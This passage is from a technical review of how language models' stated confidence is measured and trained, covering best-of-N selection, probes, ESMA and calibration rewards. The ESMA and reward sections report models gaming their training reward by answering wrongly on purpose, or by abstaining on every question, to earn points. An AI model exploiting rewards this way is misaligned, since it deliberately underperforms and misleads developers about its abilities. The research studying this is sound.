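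The "sure" score behaves differently because it has a ceiling. Scores on easy questions are already near the ceiling and cannot rise much, so the gap between easy and hard questions narrows. Stated percentages are probably closer to this case, since models mostly give a few high values. If a model gives 100% to most of its single answers, the best of 16 will nearly always have a score of 100%.

Selection can also harm the ranking. In the earlier example of slips, it discards the errors that a threshold would have caught and leaves the confident errors.

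There is therefore good evidence that selection makes confidence too high, but whether it improves or worsens the ranking depends on the score. No published study appears to have tested the ranking directly, which would mean comparing the type-2 AUROC of single answers with that of selected answers to the same questions. Zhuang, Su and colleagues measured calibration and error rates above a threshold, and Lovén and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination.

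### Using a score after selection

An operator who wants to show users a confidence figure should calibrate it on returned answers, with the same N that the system uses. Calibrating on 500 questions with 16 samples each requires the model to write 8,000 answers, but someone has to mark only the 500 that the system returns. The calibration should use the candidates' average score as well as the winner's score, since the average carries much of the information about a question's difficulty.

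The abstention threshold also has to be set using the answers that best-of-N returns. A threshold calculated from how bad an error would be works only if the score is a true probability, and an uncorrected winning score usually isn't. Zhuang, Su and colleagues warn that changing the model that writes the answers, the kind of question or N may require recalibrating the score and setting a new threshold.

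An operator can check whether selection has helped or harmed abstention by measuring type-2 AUROC on the same questions before and after selection. The "before" measurement should use one randomly chosen sample per question, to match the one answer per question left after selection. Selection may also change accuracy, which affects AUROC, so the comparison should include the error rate at the coverage the operator intends to use.

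If the ranking has become worse, the operator can still choose the answer with the highest score but use another measure, such as the average score of all the samples or their agreement, to decide whether to release it. In the example, the number of "sure" samples works far better for this than the chosen answer's score, and counting them requires no further samples.

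## Training a model to predict its own correctness

To fine-tune a model's confidence, an engineer has it answer many questions, builds a confidence target for each question or answer, and changes the model's weights so that the confidence it gives moves closer to those targets. The engineer then tests the model on subjects left out of the training, because a model can memorise which training questions it gets wrong.

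The simplest target is the mark on one answer. Marks can teach probabilities even though each is only 1 or 0. Suppose a model is right with probability p on a group of questions and gives confidence s to all of them. Its average squared error is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on s, so the error is smallest when s equals p. But the model gives these questions the same confidence because it cannot tell them apart. If nothing in its hidden state separates its wrong answers from its right ones, no training target can enable it to distinguish them on new questions.

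| Target | Answer key needed | What it can teach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark on one answer | yes | how likely that answer is to be right, though each mark is a noisy guide |
| Share of samples that are right | yes | how often the model is right on a question, but not which of its answers is right |
| Share of samples that agree | no | how consistent the model is, with high targets for errors it repeats |
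| Score from a probe | yes, to fit the probe | whatever the hidden state reveals about correctness |

### Comparing the targets

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared the last three targets. The researchers sampled 20 answers per trivia question from Qwen3 14B, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with a new target, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited answers. The right half of the table shows averages over three other sets of factual questions.

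| Target | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share that agree | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score of each answer | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score of the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

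The share of correct samples estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe score did, yet training on it produced a worse model. To find out why, the researchers built two hybrid targets. The target that combined the probe's ranking of the answers with the shares' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other sets, while the one that combined the shares' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233. The probe's advantage therefore comes mostly from its ranking.

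This is probably because the probe's scores depend only on what is in the hidden state, so the model can learn to reproduce them. The share of correct samples also depends on facts that the hidden state does not contain, such as whether a firmly held belief is false. The model can memorise those facts for the training questions but cannot work them out for new ones.

Probe scores were not the best on every measure. ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence figure using a version of the Brier score, had a higher AUROC (0.815) on the other sets. But some of its responses also included a confidence figure in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two figures differed by more than 20 points.

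This training did not make the model better at choosing among its own answers. With 16 samples per trivia question, returning the answer with the highest trained confidence was 1.3 points less accurate than a vote weighted by that confidence. The weighted vote was not reliably better than an unweighted one.

### Accuracy tracking and consistency tracking

A trained model's confidence might follow its accuracy, or it might follow how strongly the model favours one answer. The two usually agree, because a competent model is mostly right when it strongly favours an answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* separated them using multiple-choice questions, for which the researchers could read the probability of every option directly. They defined accuracy as the probability on the right option, and output consistency as

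consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. These invented cases have four options each:

| Case | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% on the right option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option | 0.01 | 0.88 |

When a model always makes the same mistake on a question, confidence that tracks accuracy is at its lowest, but confidence that tracks consistency is as high as it is for a fact the model knows.

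The study tested ten open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers trained each model, together with a linear readout of its final hidden state, to predict its accuracy before answering. They held out whole categories for testing, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and the easiest multiplications. After fine-tuning, the models could no longer answer questions, so a system using this method would need the original weights to answer and the fine-tuned weights to estimate confidence.

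Across models and question sets, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for percentages the models stated to 0.73 for the linear readout. Training may not explain all of this increase, because the method of measuring confidence also changed. Miao and Ungar had already obtained a correlation of 0.80 from the hidden states of a model without any such training, though on different questions.

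Whether confidence tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the subject. When Qwen3.5 9B was trained on medical questions and tested on held-out medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence plotted against accuracy formed a U, because it was high where the model was reliably right, low where it was guessing, and high again where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

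The researchers attribute this to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The held-out multiplications fall between categories the models trained on, whereas ophthalmology is a separate topic from the rest of medicine. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their confidence tracked consistency instead of accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation, and some of that may reflect the difference between arithmetic and prose questions.

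The order of learning fits this account. The models' confidence began to track consistency early in training. It later tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical questions in the training set, but not on the held-out topics, as one would expect if the models were memorising their own results.

The final hidden state determines the option probabilities, so consistency can be calculated from it, and the readout might have been copying the output. To test this, the researchers retrained all the models with the readout halfway through the layers. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the readout largely stopped tracking accuracy but still tracked consistency. If it had been copying the output, the opposite would have happened.

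When a model cannot distinguish the first and third cases in the table, tracking consistency is a reasonable way to fit the training target. If 80% of such questions are of the first kind and 20% of the third, predicting 0.78 for all of them minimizes squared error. That prediction is calibrated on average and can help an operator withhold guesses, but the operator would still release the repeated errors.

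The fine-tuning in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also failed to catch errors the model made consistently. When Qwen3 14B chose the same wrong answer under all four orders of the options, every confidence score the researchers tried stayed high, averaging between 0.65 and 0.89. Probes in the earlier study of self-consistent errors by Tan, Sun and colleagues did detect many such errors, but those probes had trained on answers marked right or wrong from the same set of questions, the situation in which accuracy tracking should work best.

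### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that training also needs examples of low confidence. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the number of correct answers to set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most frequent answer to each question, followed by the target percentage. Before collecting any results, Cacioli registered the procedure and the conditions for continuing or stopping.

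The registered procedure kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not train on false statements. After training, type-2 AUROC on 1,000 new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping after this result.

The filter had removed nearly all the low targets. Gemma was right ten times out of ten on 963 of the 2,000 questions and never right on 729. The filter dropped all 729 and kept 1,107 questions, at least 87% of which had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data almost perfectly by stating 95% every time.

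Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each answer with its own target. This second experiment was exploratory, since Cacioli designed it after seeing the first one fail, and it used one model and one random seed. The paper gives the improvement as 0.168, but its own figures differ by 0.220.

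After training, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the 498 questions where it stated 95% and on 22.3% of the 494 where it stated 5%. Overall accuracy was 49.7%, 7.5 points lower than before training. An operator who released only the 95% answers would get 77% accuracy while answering about half the questions. Ranking the untrained model's answers by the entropy of their first token gave an AUROC of 0.701, which corresponds to about 71% accuracy at the same coverage if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The best probe of the untrained model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.837, higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence, without any loss of accuracy.

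On multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia answers is unlikely to have taught the model that much about exam subjects. The training also changed the format of its answers, and Cacioli had to use different software to read them. The shuffled control can't show why the scores rose because only 66 of its 498 responses were readable.

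### The answer key behind the 0.999

Cacioli compares the trained confidence with "self-consistency", defined as the number of correct answers among ten samples. This measure had an AUROC of 0.999, and Cacioli concludes that training put about 77.5% of its signal into a single response. But counting correct answers requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key can mark the answer directly. The 0.999 shows that Gemma consistently gets the same questions right or wrong, so its results on ten attempts predict its result on another.

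An operator could compute how often the ten samples agree, but not how many are right. If all ten give the same wrong answer, the number right is zero but agreement is 100%. The paper does not report an AUROC for agreement. Wang and Stengel-Eskin reported AUROCs of about 0.78 for ten-sample agreement on trivia, so Gemma's 0.774 from one response may be close to what agreement would give. The 77.5% is also misleading because it divides 0.774 by 0.999 as if chance were zero. Chance is 0.5, so the trained confidence recovers 55% of the improvement over chance.

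Each training target was set by the number of the model's samples that matched an answer key, so it is misleading to claim that the targets came from the model's own samples and "not from an external correctness oracle". The method therefore needs questions with known answers. Using agreement among the samples instead would remove the need for a key, but it would also teach the model to state high confidence in the errors it repeats.

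### ESMA

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains the answer and the self-assessment together with a method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). In one prompt the model answers a trivia question, and in a separate prompt it says yes or no to whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies:

| | Says yes | Says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
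| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

ESMA doesn't calculate how each weight affects the reward. It makes N copies of the model, adds a different set of random changes εᵢ to each copy's weights, and measures each copy's reward. It rescales these rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives Fᵢ, and updates the weights by

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the step size. Changes that helped push the weights one way, and changes that hurt push them the other way.

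Rewarding a model only for correctly predicting whether its answer is right fails, because it can always earn the reward by answering wrongly and saying no. In a trial with that reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model replied "I don't know" to every question. The joint reward discourages this only partly. If the model has a less than even chance of answering a question correctly, saying no earns 1 point whether or not it tries to answer, so it has a reason to keep trying only on questions it is more likely than not to get right.

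The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on trivia and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 42.9% | 41.9% | 0.672 | 0.751 |
| 3B | 35.7% | 51.2% | 0.601 | 0.755 |
| 7B | 50.4% | 60.7% | 0.676 | 0.747 |

The 1.5B result is the clearest evidence of better self-assessment, because that model's accuracy barely changed. The two larger models also became much better at the task, which can raise AUROC by itself.

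The paper's main measure is a type-2 d′, the z value of the share of right answers to which the model replied "yes" minus the z value of the same share for wrong answers. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 0.20 to 0.93, but this increase exaggerates what the model learned about its own knowledge. Assuming normal distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, the original AUROC of 0.672 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63. By that estimate, more than half of the gain came from making the yes-or-no reply use information already in the token probabilities.

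ESMA models trained on English trivia also improved on three other sets of short factual questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. They also did better with a single prompt, not used in training, that allowed them to answer "I don't know". The 3B model either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%. These tests show that the improvement is not tied to one prompt or one question set. However, they all use short factual questions, and the researchers did not check whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency.

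Another control tested whether models merely say yes to familiar names. The researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events and then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model was right on 51.09% of these questions, and its yes-or-no reply matched its correctness on only 48.97%. With a positive d′, those figures are possible only if it said yes to fewer than 1% of the questions. The 0.65 therefore depends on very few yes replies and is weak evidence that the model could recognise its new knowledge.

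The evolutionary method may matter less than the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised d′ to 0.70 on the 1.5B model and 0.87 on the 3B model, compared with 0.93 and 1.02 for ESMA. Fine-tuning for calibration alone cut the 1.5B model's ECE from 0.804 to 0.078 but raised AUROC only to 0.699. ESMA's score is requested without showing the answer, so it can support abstention but not best-of-N selection.

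### Rewards for calibrated confidence

To reward calibration as well as correctness, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward for a right answer. With y as the mark and s as the confidence,

reward = y − (s − y)²

A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one stated with 10% earns −0.01. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

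p² − (s − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating s = p for whichever answer it gives, and by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term prevents the kind of cheating that ESMA's researchers saw. Without it, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.21, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Including the term raises the honest answer's average reward to 0.09 and leaves the deliberate error's at 0.

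Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in this sense. Doubling the confidence penalty breaks the scheme, because the 30% answer then earns −0.12. Replacing the squared error with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is worse, since a deliberate error then earns a higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes cheated on real question sets, while safe rewards resisted this. Safe rewards can also lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, which would let a developer choose the less harmful error.

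Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The right half of the table shows averages over six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics and science.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
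| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

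On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by one point. The token probability of the answer gave a better ranking, with a higher AUROC, so an operator who only wanted to withhold doubtful answers to such questions could have used it instead.

The gain in ranking appeared on the other sets, where AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probability. ECE on those sets was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone but still seven times the HotpotQA figure. A threshold based on the stated percentages could therefore be badly wrong on a new subject. Training on mathematics instead cut ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding a short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects.

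Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model already produces. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every response in a group states 95%, the model gets no signal that 40% would have earned more. This resembles the failure of Gemma's filtered training, except that here low values are missing because the model rarely states them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a related failure in agents trained to predict whether they will complete a task. In three runs with another algorithm, PPO, early updates were so noisy that the agent settled on a constant confidence, which left no differences to reward.

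Later methods use different training signals. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the weights in conflicting directions. It replaces the mark for a single answer with the share of right answers in a group of samples, which is less noisy. But because every sample in the group gets the same target, this cannot teach the model which one to choose.

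*CalibraRL* (2026) adds a reward for abstaining and applies the method to models that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers trained a separate model on each of three question sets and tested each one on all three. How well the training transferred depended on both the training set and the test set, so an operator cannot assume that a gain measured on one subject will carry over to another.
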